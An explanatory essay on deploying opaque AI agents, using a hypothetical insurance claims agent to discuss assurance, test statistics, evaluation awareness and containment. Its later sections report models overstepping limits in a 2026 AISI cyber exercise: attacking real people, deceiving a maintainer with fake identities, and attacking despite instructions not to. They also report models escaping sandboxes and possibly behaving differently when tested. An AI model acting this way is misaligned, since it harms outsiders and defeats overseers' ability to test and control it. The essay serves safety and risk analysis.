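# Deploying AI systems that no one in the organization fully understands

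## What it means to deploy a system that nobody fully understands

An AI system is opaque when nobody can explain its outputs by inspecting its code or its parameters, the numbers set during training. The large language models behind most current AI products are opaque. Organizations use them to answer customers, write software and screen documents, and increasingly run them as agents, programs that take a series of actions to pursue a goal. The developer trains the model, the vendor sells access to it or to a product built on it, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. The developer and the vendor are often the same company. The deployer has to justify relying on the system, and contain the damage when it fails, without being able to explain how it works inside.

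A hypothetical home insurer has bought an agent that runs on the vendor's servers and settles 20,000 claims a month. The agent reads the claim form, policy, photographs and repair quotes, then pays or refuses the claim. Staff can see these inputs and the decision, but when the agent refuses one customer's claim for a burst pipe and pays a neighbor with the same policy and similar damage, nobody on staff can explain why.

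### Why the developer cannot explain the model either

In the insurer's old claims software, a programmer had written a rule that refused any claim dated after the policy lapsed, and anyone with access to the code could find it. A trained model's behavior isn't written out in rules like this, but develops during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a neural network passes data through layers of simple processing units, called neurons, linked by connections whose strengths are called weights. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. Over many rounds, the network develops internal features that no person specified. In an image model, for example, early layers represent edges and later ones represent faces or whole objects. Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at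 Redwood Research, told VandeHei and Allen for *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers have much less ability to design specific behaviors than in traditional software and are instead "sort of growing it".

A developer can have all of a large model's weights and still not understand why it behaves as it does. There are billions or trillions of weights, and the model represents information across many neurons at once, so researchers struggle to isolate the part responsible for a given behavior. A developer could log every multiplication that led from a claim file to a refusal without finding a reason that a claims manager would recognize. Knowing how the model was trained is not enough either, because the mathematical target of training captures only part of what the developer wants. For example, predicting the next word in a text is a different goal from giving accurate and useful answers.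 Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviors. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has also written that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work".

Some researchers think this picture is too pessimistic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who helped establish the view of networks as tangled black boxes, now holds that most neurons are readable, based on an audit of the model Qwen3-32B. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that this stretches the word "readable" too far. The disagreement matters less for the insurer than one might expect. Even if every neuron had a describable role,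 explaining one refusal would require showing how a great many of them combined on that particular file, and a customer of a hosted product usually has no access to the neurons.

There are also signs that developers' understanding of their own models could weaken. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. The company added that its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they keep to their intended goals "may decline as a result". Companies draft such disclosures to cover whatever might go wrong, so this one is a warning about the direction of change and doesn't measure its extent.

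### What the vendor knows, and what the staff know separately

The vendor has some of the information the insurer lacks. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed, in part for legitimate reasons such as intellectual property and security. Developers also keep some models unreleased. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a risk report covering a model that Anthropic had no current plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of that model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. It knew far more about the model than any outsider but was still finding it harder to assess. A deployer should distinguish what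 the vendor hasn't disclosed from what the vendor doesn't understand either, since a contract or an audit can only obtain information the vendor already has.

Organizations create much of their own ignorance about the AI systems they deploy. At the insurer, claims staff know what a fair settlement looks like, the IT department knows which databases the agent can reach, and procurement has read the contract, but nobody has combined this knowledge. In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on the security of AI agents, Dykstra (2026) describes a similar case, in which an operator knows that an agent changed a firewall rule but not why it chose that change over the alternatives. Dykstra calls such understanding "partial" rather than "imperfect" because an organization may understand some components very well and others not at all.

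When different people understand different parts of a system, it can do harm even if every part works. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that failures in complex systems often come from unanticipated interactions among parts that each meet their requirements, and that engineers miss these interactions when they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. Suppose the agent closes any claim whose owner ignores a request for photographs, and a separate mailing system sends those requests only by email. Both systems meet their specifications, but customers who rarely open their email lose valid claims. To find the fault, someone has to know how both systems work, but they don't need to understand neural networks.

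### Six kinds of understanding

The complaint that nobody understands the system is too general to act on. Dykstra distinguishes six kinds of understanding and argues that different people need different ones. They apply to the insurer roughly as follows.

| Kind | Question it answers | Who at the insurer needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | What parts does the system have, and how do they connect? | IT staff who link the agent to policy records and payments |
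| Behavioral | What does the system do under stated conditions? | The team that tests the agent before and after changes |
| Causal | Why did this outcome occur? | Whoever investigates a wrongly refused claim |
| Operational | What is the system doing now, and what should a person do next? | Claims supervisors on duty |
| Assurance | What evidence supports trust in the system, and how far does that evidence reach? | Risk officers and auditors |
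| Accountability | Who can justify, challenge, reverse or answer for an action? | Executives who accept the remaining risk, and customers who contest a decision |

Software security has always worked on structural, behavioral and causal understanding. Dykstra argues that operational, assurance and accountability understanding become indispensable once software acts under delegated authority. Even when a system has full documentation, a thorough test record and a complete reconstruction of its last incident, no one may be able to say who was responsible for a decision.

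Opacity harms causal understanding the most, and it limits structural understanding to the parts of the system outside the model. The insurer can still observe behavior, monitor what the agent is doing today, collect evidence and name someone responsible for each decision. A refused customer needs to know what decision affected them and how to contest it, according to Dykstra, and has little use for the model's weights. An executive needs to know which unknowns the company is accepting and which risks it cannot pass on to the vendor. Dykstra calls the discipline of stating such limits and taking responsibility for them "accountable partial understanding."

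Other kinds of understanding still cannot fully make up for the loss of causal understanding. If the insurer finds a wrongful refusal and does not know what caused it, it cannot tell whether the case is isolated or one of several hundred, and any fix is partly a guess.

### Assurance as a bound on failures

The insurer can aim for assurance, meaning justified confidence, backed by evidence, that harmful failures stay below a stated rate. Bloomfield and Rushby, who come from the engineering of safety-critical systems, welcome work that makes an AI system more reliable, but they do not count it as assurance until someone can rationally justify a claim that failures will not exceed a given frequency. They focus on frequency because risk is usually defined as severity multiplied by frequency, so if the severity of a harm is fixed, one limits the risk by limiting how often the harm occurs.

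They roughly equate weak assurance with a failure rate of 10⁻³, modest assurance with 10⁻⁶, and strong assurance with 10⁻⁹, the level that commercial aircraft must meet for catastrophic failures. They call these allocations speculative because the right figure depends on how many systems are in use and what harm they can do. If these are rates per claim, the insurer can expect *N* × *p* failures a month, where *N* is the number of claims a month and *p* is the probability of failure on each. At 20,000 claims a month, weak assurance allows twenty harmful failures a month, modest assurance allows one in about four years, and strong assurance allows one in about four thousand years.

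The insurer has to define a harmful failure before any of this is meaningful. A payment that is slightly too low should not have the same bound as a refusal that leaves a family in an uninhabitable house. Twenty slight underpayments a month may be no worse than the human claims handlers' record, but leaving twenty families a month without a home would be hard to defend.

### Trusting the model less, or making it more trustworthy

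Engineers gain strong assurance in aircraft and nuclear plants mainly through fault avoidance. They examine the design until they have good reason to believe it has few or no faults. This requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby judge this approach infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a model's behavior by experiment and cannot see how the resulting model works.

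Under the dependability outlook, engineers trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts they can check, including guards, which are separate components that can block an input or a proposed action. Under the trustworthiness outlook, they try to build confidence in the model itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the two as ends of a spectrum. A system's position on it depends on how much its safety argument relies on the model's good behavior, and a pure dependability argument doesn't rely on it at all. Engineers of critical systems long ago developed methods similar to the dependability approach for commercial off-the-shelf components and for "software of uncertain pedigree", a description that fits a purchased claims agent fairly well.

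Bloomfield and Rushby favor the dependability end, and they complain that work at the other end often fails to assess harms realistically. They also concede that their preferred approach has a limit, because a guard often has to perceive the world, and perception often requires AI. An ordinary program can check that a payment stays within the policy limit, but it can't determine from a photograph whether a roof failed in a storm or after ten years of neglect. Wrongful refusals are even harder to guard against, because overturning one requires grounds for thinking the claim is valid. For that part of the work, the insurer either trusts a model to some degree or keeps a person on the job.

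Practitioners differ on what makes a system trustworthy. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a participant in enterprise software modernization said "I don't trust AI at all" and instead placed trust in human validation, risk assessment and quality gates. A participant who worked on insurance decision systems wanted something closer to a property of the system: no data leaks, and repeatable or grounded results. These interviews show what people want from a system, but they cannot establish whether the controls participants describe work.

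### The comparison with drugs and colleagues

People have relied for centuries on things they could not explain. Scherer (2017), in *On AI, Prescription Drugs, and Managing the Risks*, gives the example of Edward Jenner, who developed a smallpox vaccine in the 1790s, before anyone had discovered viruses and when the leading theory was that bad-smelling fumes caused contagion. Doctors today prescribe tricyclic antidepressants with only hypotheses about how they work. Society accepts such drugs because regulators require thorough testing before sale, and Scherer concludes that opaque AI should be rigorously tested rather than banned.

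Not knowing how a product works does not seem enough by itself to rule it out, and a deployer who waited for a full explanation would wait a long time. But the comparison with drugs depends on testing, which is harder to rely on for AI. A vendor can update a hosted model from one month to the next, whereas a tablet sold in a pharmacy has the same composition as the one used in the trial. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which a drug cannot do. Scherer doubted that AI would ever be regulated like drugs, so it is also unclear who would do the testing.

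Human colleagues are a harder case, because employers rely on them without inspecting how their brains work. The insurer never had a full explanation of how its human handlers reached their judgments. Dykstra agrees that human minds are no more transparent than AI systems, but argues that delegating to people depends on arrangements for accountability that software lacks.

Liability is the most obvious of these. If a claims handler approves a bad refusal, a manager can question them, their employer can discipline them, and a court can hear their testimony. Nobody is accountable for an AI agent's approval unless the insurer has assigned someone to answer for it. The law may not settle who is responsible, since Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability rules suit cases where developers, application builders, deployers and users all contribute to the outcome.

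Pace also matters because sign-offs and audits developed around the speed of human work. Reviewing each of the insurer's claims for ten minutes would take more than 3,300 hours a month, the full-time work of about twenty people, so the agent would save rather little.

Outsiders can also steer an agent more easily than they can steer a person. A fraudster has to deceive or bribe a handler whom the company has trained to expect it, but hiding an instruction in the text of a repair quote may be enough to influence the agent. A gullible handler also affects only their own files, while a trick that works on the agent may work on every claim it processes.

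People also signal doubt. They say "I don't know", refer some cases to their managers, and hedge in ways their colleagues have learned to interpret. According to Dykstra, current AI systems write with almost the same fluency whether or not they have a sound basis for what they say, and the confidence they express is only weakly related to their reliability.

Dykstra acknowledges that delegating to people is also risky, with long-standing problems such as insider fraud, groupthink and committees in which everyone assumes that someone else has checked. The reply mostly concerns things an organization can build around an agent, and is narrower than a case against software. The insurer can name an owner for the agent's decisions this week and limit the agent's volume to what its reviewers can sample properly. It cannot create the missing signals of doubt through policy, so it would have to find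 out, claim by claim, how often the agent is wrong when it sounds sure.

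## What testing and operating records can show

The insurer may be unable to find out why its agent refuses a claim, but it can measure how often the agent is wrong. Suppose experienced handlers recheck 1,200 randomly chosen decisions and find no serious errors. An executive could fairly conclude that serious errors are uncommon, but at the insurer's volume there could still be many of them.

### The rule of three

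Let *p* be the unknown probability that the agent makes a serious error on any one claim. If errors on different claims are independent, the probability of finding none in *n* checked claims is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

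With 1,200 clean checks, the bound is 3/1,200, or one in 400. At 20,000 claims a month, the checks cannot rule out as many as 50 serious errors a month, though the true number may be much lower, perhaps zero.

| Claims checked, no serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows | Time the agent takes to settle that many claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 1 in 400 | 50 a month | Under two days |
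| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 a month | Under five days |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 12 a year | Three months |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | One in about four years | 12.5 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | One in about 4,000 years | 12,500 years |

If checking a claim takes ten minutes, the insurer could reach weak assurance (one in 1,000) with 500 hours of checking, about a month's work for three people. Reaching one in 20,000 would mean rechecking everything the agent does in three months. A single insurer of this size could not reach modest assurance (one in a million).

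These figures are for a perfect record. If the handlers find one serious error among the 1,200 claims, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 79 errors a month, and with two, to 105. If the insurer then fixes the cause, strictly the count should start again, because the repaired agent is a different system. The insurer will be tempted to carry on counting as if the error had not occurred.

Sampling works much better for common errors. If handlers find slight underpayments in 60 of the 1,200 claims, the insurer can estimate that the underpayment rate is between about 4% and 6%, which is accurate enough to budget for corrections or to compare the agent with its human staff.

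### Very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no feasible amount of testing could show that software meets the failure rates required for aircraft. Running several independently written versions and comparing their outputs would not solve the problem, because the versions might fail on the same inputs, and showing that they don't would take just as much testing.

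According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about even. If the insurer's agent has handled 1,200 claims without a serious error, it has roughly even odds of handling the next 1,200, less than two days' work, without one. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same reasoning to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Demonstrating that rate would take around a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

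Regulators do certify aircraft to this standard, because they can also use evidence about the design. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if this evidence makes engineers 95% confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. The insurer lacks that confidence because its system is opaque, so on these figures the same record supports predictions only about a tenth as far ahead.

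The same problem arose with driverless cars and drew much more public attention. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers in the United States, who cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure again comes from the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

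Large driverless fleets have since made some comparisons possible. Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars, with nobody at the wheel, against human benchmarks and found significantly fewer crashes with injuries. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so measuring them takes fewer miles. For deaths, 56.7 million miles is only about a fifth of what Kalra and Paddock required. The public may also expect driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby think it plausible that the cars will have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, and showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles.

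Fleets build up evidence quickly because many copies of one system contribute to a shared record, and insurers could pool their records in the same way. Fifty companies of this size using the same agent would settle three million claims in three months. Someone would still have to check those claims, which would take 500,000 hours at ten minutes each. The companies' policies and customers would also have to be similar enough for one insurer's record to show how the agent would perform at another.

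### Where the calculation breaks down

The bound of 3/*n* holds only if the agent stays the same, nobody is trying to make it fail, future claims resemble the checked ones, and the checkers notice every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby call valid statistical testing very demanding even for a failure rate of 10⁻³. Testers have to sample at random from the operational profile (the mix of cases the system will meet in use), reproduce the real environment, and judge every result correctly. Each of these conditions is harder to meet with agents built on language models.

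When a vendor updates a hosted agent, the new model may behave worse in some respects even if it is more capable. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than the two earlier OpenAI models tested (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). A deployer could not have relied on its record with one of those earlier models to judge how Astra would behave. The same caution applies when the deployer rewrites the agent's instructions or connects it to another database.

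Home-insurance claims also rise sharply after storms. If only 40 of the 1,200 checked claims followed storms, the bound for storm claims is 3/40, or 7.5%. A bad storm that brings in 5,000 claims could then produce up to 375 serious errors, whereas applying the overall bound of one in 400 would give a maximum of about a dozen. The insurer can reduce this problem by checking more of the rare types of claim, if it knows which types matter. Errors can also cluster, because an agent that misreads one policy clause may make the same mistake for every customer with that policy.

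Random checks are of little use against fraud. An instruction hidden in a repair quote may never appear in 60,000 honest claims and then appear in every file that a fraud ring submits. Companies hire red teams to find such weaknesses first by deliberately looking for inputs that make a system fail. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but if it finds none, the company still can't estimate the failure rate, because nobody knows how the team's search compares with what a motivated fraudster will try.

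The bound also depends on how many serious errors the insurer's checkers notice. If they catch a fraction *d* of them, the upper bound on the error rate after *n* clean checks is 3/(*nd*). If they catch half, there could still be up to 100 serious errors a month after 1,200 clean checks, rather than 50. Complaints are a poor substitute for checking because customers who receive too much money seldom report it, and some who are wrongly refused give up.

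Developers can miss incidents even when they have complete logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. Few deployers could afford a search that large, and fewer would know what to look for.

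### What tests support and what they cannot

More checking would improve most of the estimates above, but it doesn't help at all with some claims about a system. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that evidence from a system's behavior, in tests or in use, cannot show that a hidden property is absent. Its main examples are hidden objectives and deception. A model that conceals such a property whenever someone tests it produces the same test record as a model that never had it.

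Suppose training has taught the claims agent to close files as fast as it can without being caught, so it reads every document carefully when a file looks like a test and skims the documents in other files. Testers who give it 1,200 old claims see careful work on all of them, and they would see the same with a million. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the agent behaved this way should still think so after the tests, because the results were equally likely either way.

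Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioral evidence sufficient to verify limits on bias, robustness to specified changes in the input, and the presence of a capability. The insurer can change only the address on a set of claims to test whether the agent treats two neighborhoods differently. It can measure how often blurring the photographs changes a decision. It can confirm that the agent can read a handwritten repair quote by watching it do so.

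Showing that a capability is missing is harder than showing that it is present. If the agent fails to extract another customer's bank details in a test, it may be unable to, or the testers may not have asked in the right way and a better attempt might succeed later. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that closer access helps evaluators draw out what a model can do, but maintain that it does not let them verify that a concealed property is absent.

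This argument depends on the model being able to tell when it is being tested. It is much weaker when staff choose claims for review only after the agent has settled them, because the agent then has no sign of a test to react to. But a random sample of live claims will probably miss behavior that appears only in unusual situations. Concealment may also be imperfect, which would give testing some chance of exposing it. Tests can therefore sometimes count as evidence against a hidden objective, but a clean test record is poor grounds for telling a regulator that there isn't one.

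### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may mention this in its answer or in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting, or it may show no sign of it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If a model recognized every test but never changed its behavior, the test results would be as informative as if it had recognized none.

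Models seem to be recognizing tests more often. According to Anthropic figures that cheema quotes, 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 contained evidence in the model's activations that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

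AISI had the same difficulty when it tested whether two other Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. Neither did so spontaneously, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved differently because they were aware of the evaluation.

Ordinary details in the insurer's test data might reveal that it is a test. A batch of old claims may have dates in the wrong year, policy numbers that don't match any live account, or a tidier set of documents than real customers send. Cleaning up the data may make the test easier for the model to detect.

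### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI gave seven AI models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to obtain protected data from a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, it left internet access on and turned off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In ten of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One of those runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a count that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

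In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it. A human reviewer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it was pursuing its assigned task.

Nine runs out of 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 36%. If AISI had tried the model only five times, it would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The range also assumes that the runs were independent. They were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. A claims agent that writes notes in customer files and reads them back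 later could pass on its mistakes similarly.

The mix of tasks also mattered. In some runs, a configuration error made the exercise look impossible within the rules. AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking the rules, though it also saw the behavior in runs where the instructions were sound. Routine claims will not show how the agent handles such tasks, so the insurer should also test it on claims it cannot properly complete, such as one that it must close but for which a required document does not exist.

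AISI discovered all this through general security monitoring, which flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began. It had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

### Replaying the incident

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had simply misunderstood its situation. The model had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise, and if it had good reason to think so, better instructions might have been enough. AISI tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

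When an agent's working record becomes too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The investigators took the summary from when the model was about to submit its malicious code and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue the task from the edited summary, and in others they asked it directly whether the attack was within scope and whether it would harm anyone.

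After about four such additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it still attacked in every observed run, even with sixteen additions. When the investigators also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm.

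The replays give a deployer little reason to treat an agent's answers in an interview as evidence of what it will do during a task. An insurer could ask its agent whether it would ever refuse a valid claim because a photograph was missing, and receive a sensible answer, yet the agent might still refuse such a claim halfway through a difficult file. The replays came from a cybersecurity exercise, and the investigators do not claim that the gap between answers and actions appears in other kinds of work, but an insurer would be unwise to assume that it doesn't.

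The written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued to an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When the investigators asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real, it often gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave more of them than any other model in the comparison. The clearly invalid arguments all supported the conclusion that would let the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, but say they don't know enough about the training to establish its cause. A claims reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation of a refusal could be persuaded by the same kind of reasoning, so the reviewer needs to start from the customer's file.

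### Why did the newer models behave better?

To see how widespread the problem was, the investigators built 100 simulated scenarios, ran eight models through them, and counted how often each model went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outside target. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did so far less often, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.3% and Opus 5.5 at zero.

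XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI interpret this improvement differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized that they were being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues found that in only 2% of runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to its intended goals and limits. The more recent Claude models did so much more often.

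Both explanations fit the results, and both may be partly right. The newer Claude models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for stopping. They may have done so because training had improved them, or because they had worked out what the testers wanted to see. Settling the question would take an experiment that varies how recognizable the test is while keeping the task the same.

Tests can also overstate the danger. A model may suspect that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing its conduct, and may then take actions it would avoid if it thought real people were involved. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. AISI still counts its attacks as violations because they went beyond the task and its instructions, but they are uncertain evidence of what the model would do on the open internet.

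A rate of zero can also reflect practical obstacles rather than restraint. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in these scenarios, but the main reason it gave for stopping was such obstacles. A more capable model might overcome them, and the two OpenAI models that followed it did attempt delivery. If the insurer's agent has never sent money to the wrong account, the insurer has reason to find out whether the agent declined to do so or the payment system blocked it.

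Unlike AISI, the insurer can check real work after the fact. It could give the agent 1,200 old claims as an announced test, then have handlers recheck 1,200 live claims that the agent had processed with no sign that they would be reviewed. If minor errors turned up in 24 of the test claims and 48 of the live ones, the difference would probably not be due to chance. If the two sets were otherwise alike, the insurer would then have good reason to distrust its test scores. The comparison works only for fairly common errors. A serious error that occurred in one in 1,000 claims would appear about once in each sample, too rarely for the insurer to tell whether the agent was more careful when told about the test.

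## Limits on what the system may do

The insurer can prevent some harm from errors it hasn't found by restricting what its agent may do. It could let the agent settle small water-damage claims but not fire claims, and have the payment software reject anything over $5,000. Such restrictions form a behavioral envelope, the stated set of conditions and actions within which a system may operate, together with a mechanism that enforces it. Enforcing an envelope doesn't require understanding the system. If the agent proposes to pay $80,000 for a leaking tap, the software can block the payment without anyone knowing why the agent proposed it.

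### How an envelope works

Designers first state the conditions in which the system may operate, which engineers of vehicles and aircraft call its operational design domain. A self-driving car's domain might include freeways but exclude city streets. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that designers can sometimes change the task itself to make it easier to guard. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need the sophisticated AI perception it would need in traffic.

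Some component has to detect when the system is leaving its domain, block the action, and substitute a safe one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a specified part of the airspace. AI flies the aircraft, but a conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the AI if the aircraft crosses the boundary. Neither conventional system uses machine learning, so engineers can verify both by established methods. The argument that the aircraft will stay in its airspace therefore doesn't depend on how well the AI flies.

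The insurer might limit its agent to water-damage claims under $5,000, on standard policies, with complete documents and no injuries. An ordinary program can check most of these conditions before the agent opens the file. Relevant facts may emerge later, such as a collapsed ceiling listed in a repair quote, so the program should check again before each payment or refusal. If a claim fails a check, the program blocks the decision and sends the file to a human handler. The insurer can widen these limits as the agent builds a track record.

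Choosing the fallback takes more thought than it does for a train, because a train is usually safe once it stops, while a stopped claim can leave a family with nowhere to sleep. A better fallback might pay for a week in a hotel whenever the policy covers it, then hold the rest of the claim for a handler. The insurer also needs enough handlers. If a storm sends 5,000 claims outside the domain, spending ten minutes on each would take about 830 hours, a month's work for five people. Without those people, managers will be tempted to loosen the limits just when the agent faces unfamiliar claims.

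### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a well-developed version of this idea called the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) explains how a simple controller that engineers can verify can protect a machine from the mistakes of a complex one that they can't. The complex controller performs better and runs the machine most of the time, but a third component, the decision logic, hands control to the simple one when necessary. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws developed for the older 747.

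The handover has to happen while the machine is still in a recoverable state, meaning one from which the simple controller can bring it back to safety. Before passing on each command from the complex controller, the decision logic predicts the state that the command would lead to, with a margin for error. If that state is recoverable, it passes the command on. Otherwise, it gives control to the simple controller. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the complex controller does. Engineers have to verify the simple controller, the predictions and the measurements of the machine's state, but not the complex controller.

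Insurance has no equations of motion, but some mistakes are easier to recover from than others. Nothing is lost while a payment is waiting for release, but once the money reaches a fraudster's account it may be gone within minutes, so the check has to come before the transfer. The insurer can reverse a wrongful refusal if the customer is still in touch and hasn't suffered too much in the meantime. Its old claims software could serve as the simple controller, perhaps paying undisputed claims under $500 by fixed rules and queuing everything else.

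Simple fallbacks tend to be expensive to use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants need theirs less often because they add a layer between normal control and shutdown. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds while it continues to operate, and a highly assured shutdown system takes over if the other two fail. The limitation system doesn't have to meet the plant's safety target, because the shutdown system does that. The insurer could similarly have a second AI model check doubtful decisions before they reach the fixed rules. Fewer files would then go to handlers, and the fixed rules would still apply if the second model made a mistake.

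### Limits for a language-model agent

Permissions determine which records the agent can read and which operations it can carry out. The insurer should enforce them in its databases and payment software, because an agent given an instruction might not follow it. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when its instructions forbade it. If the agent's account has no permission to change a customer's bank details, the agent can't change them even if a forged document leads it to try.

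Spending caps limit losses from unforeseen errors. Suppose the agent pays an average of $1,500 on about 670 claims a day, or roughly $1 million. A daily cap of $1.3 million leaves some room for busy days and sets the most the insurer could lose to the agent's payments in a day. But caps only restrict payments, so they wouldn't stop an agent that refused every claim.

Refusals therefore need a different control, and human review may be affordable. If the agent refuses one claim in ten, handlers would review 2,000 refusals a month before customers receive them. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take about 330 hours, the work of two people. The insurer would keep most of the savings from automation while having a person check for the error that ordinary software is worst at catching.

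Making actions reversible gives the other controls more time to work. The insurer can hold each payment for a day while it checks for duplicates, and keep the old version of any record the agent edits. It can also run the agent in an isolated environment that connects only to the systems the agent needs. A hidden instruction to send customer files to an outside address should then fail because the agent can't connect to that address.

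### Containing and halting models at OpenAI

Isolation can fail against a capable model. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this in July 2026 and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls.

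*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI redesigned its networks so that compromising one job or supporting service would not by itself give a model access to the internet. The company also added monitoring that works in stages. Detectors that need little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

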